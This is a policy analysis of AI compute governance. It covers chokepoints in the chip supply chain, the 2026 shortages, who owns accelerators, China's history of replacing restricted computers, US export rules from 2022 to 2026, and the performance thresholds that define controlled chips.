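Orders placed with TSMC provide a check on the number of designers. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has secured about 60% of the capacity for TSMC's main advanced packaging process, Broadcom 15% and AMD 11%. Those shares give an effective number of about 2.5 designers, close to the 2.2 from Epoch AI's estimates, although Broadcom's share combines several customers.

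More competition among designers could raise their effective number well above 2.2 without changing the numbers for the other stages. If Nvidia's share fell to 40%, Google's rose to 30%, and three others had 10% each, the effective number of designers would be 3.6. If all five still used TSMC, the effective number of foundries would stay at 1.2.

The index measures how suppliers divide up sales but not how easily a buyer can replace one of them, which is an important weakness. For example, memory may have more effective suppliers than chip design does, but if all three memory makers have sold their output in advance, a buyer that one turns away can't simply go to another.

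### Evidence of a shortage

All three main components of an accelerator have been in short supply in 2026. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines make Nvidia's newest Rubin chips and Google's TPU v7. CNAS reports that these lines ran at about 70% of planned capacity in early 2025 and at around 100% or more from late 2025, partly because TSMC postponed maintenance. Customers have booked TSMC's 2-nanometre capacity through 2028 and all the output of a planned Arizona factory on which construction had not begun. TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity.

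Rental prices also support this. Computing power normally gets cheaper as newer chips arrive, but in spring 2026 renting an H100, a chip from 2023, cost more than it had several years earlier.

Sources disagree about which component was scarcest. In May 2026 Tom's Hardware called packaging a tighter constraint than wafers, while CNAS cited an assessment that packaging was "tight but easing" and considered wafers and memory scarcer. Google's experience is some evidence that packaging was the tighter constraint. Analysts cut their forecast for its 2026 TPU production from four million chips to three million, reportedly for lack of packaging. Epoch AI notes one analyst's claim that the TPU shortage forced Google to buy Nvidia chips in large quantities. Nvidia's reservations of packaging capacity may therefore help it keep customers who would rather use their own chips.

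Memory is scarce partly because HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as the ordinary memory in phones and PCs. When producers make more HBM, they make less of other kinds, and the price of some ordinary memory rose by over 600% in 2025. SK Hynix's chief executive has said the shortage could last until 2030.

Manufacturers have been slow to add capacity because they remember earlier gluts. The memory industry had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s. They repeatedly started factories during booms and finished them after demand had fallen, and most went bankrupt or merged. TSMC and the main memory makers spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had already set off the rush for AI chips. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, has said he is "very nervous" about whether the demand is real. The risk of overbuilding also discourages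 newcomers, which is a reason to expect these stages to stay concentrated.

A shortage can also make an export ban easier to sustain. In March 2026, when uncertainty about the rules held up sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, the company moved its TSMC capacity to Rubin chips that American customers had already ordered. A ban costs a vendor little if another buyer is waiting for chips made with the same capacity. CNAS therefore argues that every chip sold to China is one fewer for the United States and its allies.

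That argument holds only while factories are full. Wei expected supply to catch up with demand in 2027 at the earliest. If it does, a refused sale will again mean lost revenue, and vendors will have more reason to lobby against controls. The chokepoint would still exist, because TSMC would still be the main foundry.

### What could loosen the earlier stages

A new leading-edge factory takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. TSMC is investing $165 billion in Arizona, where it already makes 4-nanometre chips at its first factory and plans to build five more. These factories will ease the shortage and put more production under American law, but they won't give customers another foundry to choose from.

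Samsung and Intel could do that. They are TSMC's only established rivals at the leading edge outside China, and Samsung has a $16.5 billion contract to make Tesla's AI6 chip. If TSMC's share of advanced chips fell to 60%, with 30% for Samsung and 10% for Intel, the effective number of foundries would rise from 1.2 to 2.2, matching the effective number of designers today. But customers can't switch quickly, because engineers have to redo much of a chip's layout for another company's process. Elon Musk has also talked about building his own factories, which would take even longer to matter.

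A stronger Samsung or Intel would weaken a plan that relied on TSMC alone. It would do less harm to a plan that relied on a group of allied governments, since such chips would be made in South Korea and the United States as well as Taiwan. Both companies also buy their EUV machines from ASML, so the lithography chokepoint would remain.

New memory plants raise a similar point. If Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron build them, there will be more memory but still only three main suppliers. A fourth supplier would have to master HBM and survive the next glut. (The likeliest candidates are Chinese companies, which a later section covers.)

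Without EUV, chipmakers can print a fine pattern on older deep-ultraviolet machines by splitting it into several coarser patterns and exposing the wafer once for each. Each extra exposure takes time and has to line up with the others, so the factory makes fewer chips and discards more of them. Electron beams can draw very fine patterns without ASML's machines, but they draw them bit by bit, which is too slow for mass production.

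ASML's position therefore looks the most durable, since a rival would probably need decades to replace its machines. TSMC's position could weaken much sooner. Samsung already has factories and a large customer, and each new plant takes two to four years, so it could take significant business from TSMC within the five and a half to eight years that Ansari's estimates allow for controls inside chips.

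### Who owns the chips

A few companies own most accelerators and can decide who uses them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had the most, with about five million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the total. TPUs made up almost four million of those, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

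In-house chips help to explain why ownership became more concentrated. The five companies accounted for only a little over half of Nvidia's data-centre sales, but Epoch AI assigns every TPU made up to the end of 2025 to Google and every Trainium chip to Amazon. Google's chip programme thus shifted some of the world's dependence from Nvidia to Google. Ownership may now be becoming less concentrated. Google has opened TPUs to outside buyers, and Nvidia said that its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026 came mainly from customers other than the five.

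Ownership is still far less concentrated than manufacturing. If Google has 25%, the other four share 46%, and many small owners divide the rest, the effective number of owners is between six and nine. But the five largest owners are all American. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) describes an Epoch AI study that found the United States took 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity from 2022 on, and 78% in the first half of 2026. US rules on large owners would therefore reach most of the world's AI compute without any foreign consent, but other governments would have to trust the US government to enforce them.

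The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that train models on them. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these median estimates for the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million |
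| Anthropic | 1.2 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million |

Together the five developers used about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that customers had bought about 20 million by then and were running perhaps 16 million, so the five would have used just under 40% of working capacity. A regulator who watched only these developers would miss most of the hardware on which someone else could train a large model.

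Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will control most of the world's available AI compute by 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. Patel expects the two to take half of all new capacity by the end of 2027 and new chips to do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, so recent purchases would outweigh all older capacity. The forecast assumes that the industry adds 50 gigawatts in 2027 and 70 in 2028, but TSMC and the memory makers may not be able to supply enough chips for that.

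### Moving controls to the factory or the cloud

If Nvidia's share falls, governments can move some controls from chip designers to their manufacturers. An export rule could limit which companies TSMC may make large AI chips for, regardless of who designs them. But TSMC knows who ordered the chips, not who will eventually use them, so the rule couldn't replace checks on later sales. It would also need Taiwan's cooperation and wouldn't affect chips TSMC has already made.

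Such a move would weaken a chip registry less. Companies in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so an inspector there could record each accelerator soon after it is finished. Because packaging is so concentrated, Epoch AI has already been able to do a rough version of this, using public customs records to estimate which countries received the chips. However, customs records don't show where a chip goes after it crosses the border, and a registry wouldn't either unless owners had to report resales. More packaging plants in other countries would also make the chips harder to count.

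Controls inside chips are much harder to move. TSMC can see a chip's layout, so a government could forbid it from making accelerators without an approved security circuit. But the circuit would be useless without the designer's firmware and keys, so the government would have to persuade each new designer to cooperate and test its system, even if Broadcom does the physical layout for several of them.

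Rules for cloud providers don't depend on who designed the chips. A large training job is just as reportable on TPUs as on Nvidia's hardware. Five companies own 71% of the capacity, and the rest belongs to others, including smaller cloud companies, Chinese owners and developers with their own data centres. Anthropic would join that last group for any TPUs it bought and ran itself, and Google would then no longer see how it used them.

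Such rules are even harder to apply to Google, which designs the chips, owns the data centres and trains leading models in them. No separate provider could report on its training runs, so a regulator would have to rely on Google's own reports or send inspectors.

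## How buyers who are cut off build replacements

Google can buy Nvidia's accelerators but designs its own because they cost less. Buyers under an export ban can't get the better product at any reasonable price, so they will accept a slower replacement that takes years to arrive. India, Russia and China all built replacements for American supercomputers, and China is now doing the same for AI chips on a much larger scale.

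### India, Russia and China before 1995

The Indian weather bureau installed a Cray X-MP supercomputer in 1986, but American safeguards kept the country's other scientists from using it. India decided to build its own supercomputers because of these restrictions and the high price of foreign machines, according to *Building on the Basics*, the Stanford study of export controls. India had no factory that could make fast processors, so its engineers bought ordinary ones. They used the transputer, a British microprocessor with built-in links for passing data to other chips, and Intel's i860, which was better at arithmetic. In 1992 they introduced the Param 8600, which had a peak speed of 1.5 billion operations a second with 64 processors.

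That was six or seven times the peak of a single X-MP processor, but only about a tenth of what Cray's largest machine could do by then. The peak was also hard to reach, because programmers had to split each problem into pieces that could run on 64 processors at once. In 1995 the Param's maker employed over a hundred software developers, and moving programs to parallel machines was still one of their main concerns. Even so, customers had installed more than 30 Params, including some in Canada, France, Germany and Britain.

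The Soviet Union tried to make everything itself. Its designers were not free to use Western components, and its chip factories were far behind. Goodman, Levin and colleagues, a group of American and Russian specialists, report in *High-Performance Computing* (1994) that these factories could not reliably mass-produce chips with more than about 30,000 transistors, when Western chips could hold over a million. Soviet designers tried to compensate by using many slow processors together. The Elbrus-2, the most powerful machine they put into series production, had ten processors. A later machine, the MKP, passed its state tests around 1990, but its makers built only four because they ran out of paying customers. By then Russian institutes had also turned to Western processors, the transputer and the i860.

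In 1978, China began work on an equivalent of the first Cray supercomputer, and it finished the machine, the Galaxy-1, in 1983. The Galaxy-II followed in 1992, and users reportedly did productive work on it. At least a dozen other Chinese institutes started their own projects, many using Western microprocessors.

Export controls could do little to restrict these microprocessors, because manufacturers made them in batches of 100,000 or more and a smuggler could pack hundreds into a suitcase. Software was a bigger obstacle. Goodman, Levin and colleagues note that Intel had spent hundreds of person-years on the system software for its own parallel computers, without which the hardware was "all but useless". A country that had bought the same chips still had to develop its own system software.

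Even a slow computer can be enough for a few important jobs. The paper's Russian authors, one of whom worked at a nuclear weapons laboratory, thought that Soviet scientists had compensated very successfully for slow computers in high-priority work by using better models and algorithms. This is hard to check because little of that work was published in the West.

### Tianhe-2 and the refused Xeon Phi chips

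In June 2013 China's Tianhe-2 became the world's fastest supercomputer. The National University of Defense Technology had built it with 48,000 Intel Xeon Phi chips and planned to install newer ones in 2015, which would have raised its peak speed from 55 petaflops to more than 100 (a petaflop is a thousand teraflops). In February 2015 the US Commerce Department put the university and three supercomputing centres on its list of restricted buyers because it believed they had used Tianhe-2 and an earlier machine in work on nuclear explosives. The department also refused Intel a licence to supply the chips for the upgrade.

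The university instead used the Matrix-2000, an accelerator it had designed itself. At about 2.5 teraflops, it was more than twice as fast as the Xeon Phi chips already in the machine, but somewhat slower than the generation Intel released in 2016. The upgraded computer, Tianhe-2A, entered the Top500 supercomputer ranking in June 2018, about three years late. Intel discontinued the Xeon Phi line the same year, so the university would soon have needed another supplier anyway.

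Another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, was ready much sooner. It used 40,960 processors of Chinese design and took first place in the ranking in June 2016. It reached 93 petaflops on the ranking's main test, compared with 34 for the original Tianhe-2. On a second test, which depends more on moving data than on arithmetic, TaihuLight reached only 0.37 petaflops, compared with 0.58 for Tianhe-2. TaihuLight was therefore worse for many ordinary programs, although a Chinese team that wrote software specially for it won the 2016 Gordon Bell Prize, a leading supercomputing award, for simulating the atmosphere.

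| Replacement | Peak speed | Machine it stood in for | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elbrus-2, Soviet Union, mid-1980s | 0.094 billion operations a second | Cray-1 (1976), 0.16 billion | About 9 years |
| Galaxy-1, China, 1983 | 0.1 billion | Cray-1 | 7 years |
| Galaxy-II, China, 1992 | 0.4 billion | Four-processor Cray X-MP (1984), about 0.8 billion | 8 years |
| Param 8600, India, 1992 | 1.5 billion | India's restricted Cray X-MP (1986), about 0.2 billion per processor | 6 years |
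| TaihuLight, China, 2016 | 125 petaflops | Tianhe-2 with new Xeon Phi chips (planned for 2015), over 100 petaflops | About 1 year |
| Tianhe-2A, China, 2018 | 101 petaflops | The same | About 3 years |

The delays became much shorter, but the 2015 refusal can't have started the work on TaihuLight. Nobody could design a processor and build a supercomputer with 40,960 copies of it in 16 months. An earlier chip from the same family had powered a Chinese supercomputer in 2011, and the university was already presenting plans for the Matrix-2000 in July 2015. The refusal probably removed a competitor to two projects that were well under way.

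Buyers that designed their own chips could still lose access to the factories that made them. In 2021 the US government restricted seven more Chinese supercomputing organisations, including Phytium, a processor designer whose chips TSMC made. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Phytium.

### The US chip rules from 2022 to 2026

The United States has tightened and relaxed its rules on AI chips for China several times since October 2022. The first version barred Nvidia's A100 and anything faster. Becher (2025), in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, describes the aim as keeping fast processors from the Chinese military and surveillance agencies. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for China that the rules still allowed, and officials then had to decide whether to restrict those too. (The next section explains the technical limits.)

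| Date | US decision | Result for Chinese buyers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences required for the A100 and faster chips | Nvidia sells modified versions, such as the H800 |
| October 2023 | Broader rules that cover the modified versions | Nvidia designs the much slower H20 |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Chinese chipmakers lose their foreign suppliers after a rush to stock up |
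| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for the whole world | Little, since the next administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule |
| April 2025 | Halt to H20 sales | Nvidia loses its main legal product |
| July 2025 | H20 and AMD's MI308 allowed again, soon with a 15% fee to the US government | Sales can resume |
| December 2025 | President Trump agrees to sales of the H200 | A chip about six times as fast as the H20 becomes available, with a licence |
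| November 2026 | Controls on remote access | Renting advanced chips abroad becomes harder |

By the time the US government offered the H200, the Chinese government no longer wanted companies to rely on it. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026) reports that officials had begun to push public agencies and companies towards domestic chips. They also required approval for imports. On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the US export agency, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. If so, the delay was not due to a lack of American effort.

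That summer, ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies, each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). American licences are understood to allow each company up to 100,000, but James (2026) writes in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of them must stay outside the mainland. On 17 November, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company no longer intended to sell H200s to China (ServerNews' *NVIDIA больше не будет продавать Китаю ускорители H200* (2026)).

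Kress had taken over after Jensen Huang resigned amid scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. American officials also clashed over the affair. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed, and President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

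The new rule on remote access took effect two days after Kress's announcement. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. The limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, counted across linked sites. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Advanced chips for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. The rule also makes it harder for foundries to accept orders for large chips from designers that the US government has not approved.

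In early December 2026, Chinese companies could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips, and Nvidia had withdrawn the next best. Renting chips in Malaysia was about to require a licence. Chinese companies could still buy weaker Nvidia chips if their own government agreed. Congress had not yet passed the stricter bills attached to the defence bill.

### China's market in the first half of 2026

Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Associated Press (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026). Figures from the research firm IDC, seen by Reuters, show a steep fall since then. Chinese chipmakers held 41% of China's AI accelerator market in 2025 (relayed in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*). In the first half of 2026, Nvidia's share fell to 34% and Huawei's reached 28%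 (relayed in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%*, 2026).

| Supplier | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million (55%) | 678,000 (34%) |
| Huawei | 812,000 (20%) | 572,000 (28%) |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 (7%) | 7% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 (3%) | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 (3%) | 4% |
| Whole market | About 4 million | About 2 million |

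Nvidia's 678,000 accelerators were 34% of the market in the first half of 2026, so the total was about two million. The market barely grew, since that is the same rate as the four million shipped in all of 2025. Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer than a year earlier, a drop of 44%. Huawei had shipped more than 300,000 in the first half of 2025, so it gained at most 270,000, about half of what Nvidia lost. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks grew, but together they seem to have done little more than replace the chips Nvidia no longer shipped. Huawei's growth had slowed too, since it must have shipped about 500,000 in the second half of 2025.

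Accelerators other than GPUs outsold GPUs in China, with 1.016 million units, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). These chips, such as Huawei's Ascend, are not derived from graphics processors, and Chinese companies make most of them. Chinese buyers have therefore started to move away from GPUs as well as from Nvidia. Their programs will fit Nvidia's chips less well each year, which makes it harder for Nvidia to return even if the US and Chinese governments allow it.

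### Counting chips and counting computing power

A supplier's share of computing power depends on how many chips it ships (n) and how fast each one is (p):

**share of computing power = n × p / (sum of n × p over all suppliers)**

IDC counts only the number of chips shipped. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out that IDC did not say which products made up Nvidia's 34% or whether they included chips as fast as the B300. The mix matters because the chips differ greatly in speed. In 8-bit operations, the H20 is about 15% as fast as an H100, Huawei's Ascend 910C is about 76% as fast, and the H200 is equally fast.

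If all of Huawei's 572,000 accelerators were 910Cs, they would provide about 435,000 H100-equivalents of compute. Nvidia's 678,000 would provide about 100,000 if they were all H20s, less than a quarter of Huawei's total, or 678,000 if they were all H200s, about one and a half times Huawei's total.

Nvidia's chips were probably much closer to the H20. Kessler's testimony rules out large legal shipments of H200s in that half-year, and Nvidia's revenue also suggests weaker chips. Faisal reports revenue of $2.4 billion a quarter from Nvidia's less advanced chips in China. At that rate over six months, 678,000 accelerators would have sold for about $7,000 each, compared with about $37,000 for a B200. This is only a rough check, because the quarter may not fall within IDC's half-year. Huawei may therefore already supply more new computing power inside China than Nvidia does legally, despite its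 smaller share of units.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates that Chinese companies still own just over 5% of the world's AI computing power. That is roughly one million of the 20 million or so H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025. IDC counted four million cards shipped in China in 2025 alone, so even if Chinese companies had owned nothing before then, the average card had at most about a quarter of an H100's computing power.

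The 5% figure understates what Chinese developers can use. Epoch AI leaves out smuggled chips, and it assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so chips that ByteDance rents in a Malaysian data centre to train a model may not count towards China's total. Measuring capacity in H100-equivalents also undervalues the H20 for running finished models, because the H20 can read its memory slightly faster than an H100. Still, American companies own many times more capacity, and no plausible correction would close that gap.

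### Performance, yield, memory and lithography

Huawei makes up for slower chips by using more of them, much as the Soviet designers did. Its CloudMatrix system, introduced in 2025, joins 384 Ascend 910Cs with optical links. SemiAnalysis estimated that it provided about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip rack of that time but used nearly four times as much electricity. China can generate a lot of electricity, so the extra power use may be tolerable. The extra chips are more of a problem, because each needs silicon and memory that China finds hard to produce.

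Most of Huawei's silicon comes from SMIC, China's leading foundry. SMIC has no EUV machines, and the repeated exposures it relies on instead lower its yield, the share of good dies on a wafer. In a simple model:

**yield = e^(−A × D)**

In a simple model, the share of dies that work is e^(−AD), where A is the area of the die and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. Press reports in early 2025 put the yield for Huawei's AI chips at about 40%. A die in the 910C measures roughly 6.65 square centimetres, so a 40% yield implies 0.14 defects per square centimetre. If SMIC halved the defect density, the yield would rise to 63%, and the same machines would produce over 50% more good dies.

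A wafer holds about 80 dies of that size. At a 40% yield, 32 work, and since each 910C contains two, a wafer is enough for 16 accelerators. Huawei's 572,000 would require about 36,000 wafers in six months, or 6,000 a month. A large factory processes tens of thousands of wafers a month, so this is well within its capacity, even though the same production lines also make phone processors. Huawei also had a stock of foreign dies. TSMC made more than two million for it through an intermediary before cutting off the intermediary in 2024.

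Memory looks like the tighter limit. A 910C needs eight stacks of HBM, and the older 910B needs four. Huawei shipped about 1.4 million accelerators between January 2025 and June 2026, which would have required between 5.5 million and 11 million stacks. Samsung shipped about seven million stacks to China just before the December 2024 controls, which is within that range. Huawei had other stockpiles, but other Chinese chipmakers needed memory too. The controls may have had their full effect only when the stockpiles ran down in 2026 or later, which might also help explain why Huawei's growth slowed.

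China's hope of replacing foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rests mainly on CXMT, its largest maker of ordinary memory, which has been trying to produce HBM. In September 2025 Huawei announced that its next accelerators would use HBM of its own design. Huawei evidently considered replacing the foreign memory more urgent than matching it. The first of the new accelerators would read memory at 1.6 terabytes a second, a third of the rate of Nvidia's H200, and perform 8-bit operations at about half the H200's speed.

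Lithography machines should take the longest to replace. Chinese factories can keep using the deep-ultraviolet machines they bought from ASML, but doing so costs more with each new generation of chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machine. It generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for a working chip was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Commercial production would take longer still. If the report is right, ASML's monopoly on EUV machines may still end sooner than the decades it spent developing them would suggest.

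The last limit is in training. Chinese suppliers had more than half of the domestic market by July 2026, but Nvidia still dominated the training of leading models (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). A fault that hardly matters when a chip answers one customer's question can stop a weeks-long training run on thousands of chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, ran into persistent problems and returned to Nvidia's, keeping Huawei's for inference. Replacement therefore seems to begin with less demanding work, as it did with the Param. But inference brings in revenue and gives engineers practice, and both will help Huawei with training later.

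### Whether the controls created the rival industry

Huang often argued that the controls forced Nvidia to hand Huawei a market worth $50 billion. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, calls a rival Chinese industry the inevitable result of the controls. This is plausible because, while Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's chips, few had a reason to rewrite their software for Huawei's chips or put up with those chips' faults. The ban gave Huawei hundreds of thousands of sales that might otherwise have gone to Nvidia. Unlike Symbolics, Huawei therefore had money for new designs.

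Supporters of controls reply that China would have built the industry anyway. It had been trying to replace American computers since 1978. It set up a national chip fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency in chips an official goal in 2015. Huawei announced its Ascend line in October 2018, seven months before the first US restrictions on the company and four years before the rules on AI chips. If the industry was coming anyway, the controls did little long-term harm and left China with fewer chips for some years.

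The two sides also have different controls in mind. A ban on finished accelerators raises demand for Chinese ones, while a ban on lithography machines and HBM limits how many Chinese companies can make. With both bans in force, Chinese suppliers should win a large share of a slow-growing market, as IDC's figures show. Selling accelerators while restricting chipmaking tools would do the most to discourage a rival industry, but it would also give China the computing power that the controls are meant to deny it.

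Even if controls do speed up a rival, they may still be worth it. Suppose that China would match American chips after T₀ years without controls and after T₁ years with them. Let s be the yearly value, to the government that imposes the ban, of denying China the chips. Let k be the yearly value of keeping China as a dependent customer, which includes revenue and the option of cutting it off later. The ban is the better choice if s × T₁ is greater than k × T₀, or:

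**s / k > T₀ / T₁**

If a ban shortens China's path from 15 years to 8, each year of denial has to be worth nearly twice as much as a year of dependence. If it shortens the path only from 10 years to 9, denial has to be worth just 11% more. These numbers are invented, but the formula shows what people disagree about. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous or militarily decisive within a few years will think s is very large, and may support a ban while agreeing with Ball about its effect. Someone who expects slower change will care more about who leads the chip industry in 2040. (The formula values all years equally, which is unfair to the first group, because a ban pays off early.)

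### What evidence could separate the two views

The timing of investment is the most direct evidence of whether the controls created the industry. If they did, spending on Chinese accelerators, the number of engineers working on them and orders from private companies should have grown much faster after October 2022 than before. But AI spending rose sharply everywhere after ChatGPT appeared the next month, so a before-and-after comparison would overstate the controls' effect. It would be better to compare accelerators with Chinese industries whose products no foreign government withheld from China. China became a leading producer of batteries and electric cars without such a ban, which suggests that its industrial policy can achieve a lot on its own.

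Researchers could also compare stages of the chip supply chain. China lost access to EUV machines around 2019, to the best accelerators in 2022 and to HBM at the end of 2024. Chinese work on each should speed up soon after access was lost if bans drive replacement, or follow the state's schedule if state plans do. CXMT's work on HBM would be a good test because China could buy from foreign suppliers until recently.

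Chinese buyers did not return to Nvidia in large numbers when the United States relaxed its rules, either after H20 sales resumed in July 2025 or after President Trump agreed to H200 sales. Because the Chinese government was restricting imports, the low sales are weak evidence that companies had switched for good. Their applications for import licences would be better evidence of what they wanted. ByteDance and Tencent each took their 10,000 H200s when they were allowed to, which suggests that they still preferred Nvidia's chips for some work.

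China's import limits also fit both views. Its government turned away better chips, so it evidently wants a domestic industry for its own sake. But it set no such limits while supply from Nvidia was reliable, and after the April 2025 halt any buyer would have worried about another.

TaihuLight and the early Ascend chips show that China would have designed its own processors without the controls, but Nvidia's 95% share shows that Chinese companies were hardly buying them. Present evidence suggests that many customers turned to Chinese chips because of the controls. The controls therefore probably brought forward the growth of Chinese chip design by some years, while the limits on tools and memory held back production. Whether the two effects cancel out will depend on how soon CXMT and SMIC overcome those limits.

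### What a second supply chain does to governance plans

An export ban on finished chips becomes less effective as the denied country's own chips improve. Under the Stanford study's rule, a control threshold has to stay above what that country can make for itself. Once Huawei could make the 910C in quantity, refusing to sell China the much slower H20 limited how many chips it could get, but not how fast its best chips were. A ban on the B300 still limits performance, because the B300 is several times as fast as anything Huawei sells. Banning slower chips also matters more when a country is short of memory, because imported accelerators come with memory already attached.

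Controls on tools and memory should last longer, as long as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea put up with the lost sales.

A registry or security feature that American law imposes on Nvidia and AMD will not apply to Chinese accelerators. Huawei's share of world capacity is still small, so a registry that leaves it out might cover more than 90% of AI computing power today. The missing few per cent could still be enough to undermine a treaty. A million H100-equivalents is far more than one large training run needs, and Chinese companies could in principle gather a good part of their chips in one place.

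A treaty that includes China would be in a better position because China's supply chain also has chokepoints. SMIC makes most of the country's advanced AI chips, and few Chinese companies can even try to make HBM. Inspectors could watch those factories much as they could watch TSMC's, if the Chinese government let them in.

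## When chip designs change and the legal definition does not

An export ban on accelerators has to define which chips it covers. The US rules, like the later supercomputer controls, do this with measurements, such as how many operations a chip performs each second. Any measurement suits the chips that were useful when officials chose it, as the history of Mtops showed. US officials have already changed the test for AI chips once since 2022, and Nvidia sold China a chip that fell just outside each version.

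### The measurements in the AI chip rules

The first test appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). (The bureau runs export controls for the US Commerce Department.) A chip for China needed a licence if it met both of these conditions:

- It could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, not counting memory.
- Its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on, came to at least 4,800.

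A chip scores 4,800 if it performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which put it just over the threshold with a score of 4,992. Its links carry 600 gigabytes a second.

The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia needed to lower only one number. It cut the A100's link speed to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result as the A800, then did the same to the H100 and sold it as the H800. The H800's arithmetic score was more than three times the limit, yet it needed no licence. Chinese companies could buy it for nearly seven months, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank.

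The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the condition on links and introduced two formulas:

**total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

**performance density = TPP / die area in square millimetres**

MacTOPS is how many trillion times a second a chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. Chipmakers count each of these as two operations, so the speed on the data sheet is normally 2 × MacTOPS. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest score counts.

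A data-centre chip falls in the strictest category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. A milder category covers chips with a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of 1.6 to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of 3.2 to 5.92. Exporters could ship these after notifying the bureau and waiting 25 days for objections. Chips that vendors do not design or market for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800.

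| Chip | TPP | Density | Links (GB/s) | Memory speed (TB/s) | 2022 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2.0 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2.0 | Free | Restricted |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.4 | Free | Restricted |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4.8 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 | Free | Free |

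The density condition is meant to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. Buyers had got around the Mtops limits in the same way, as Lewis recalls in *H200*, an essay on failed export controls. If a vendor split the H100's design into nine equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,759 and the same density as the H100, so each would need a licence. If the vendor split it into ten, each would have a TPP of 1,583, which is below the floor of 1,600, and would not need one. But the ten chips would have to exchange data over much slower connections, so the floor seems reasonable.

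The H20 uses the same 814-square-millimetre die as the H100, with most of its arithmetic capacity disabled. The unused area lowered the chip's performance density, which helped keep it unrestricted. With the same performance on a die of 740 square millimetres or less, the H20 would have fallen into the milder category, and on one of 400 or less, into the strictest. Making the larger die used factory capacity that could have gone to better chips.

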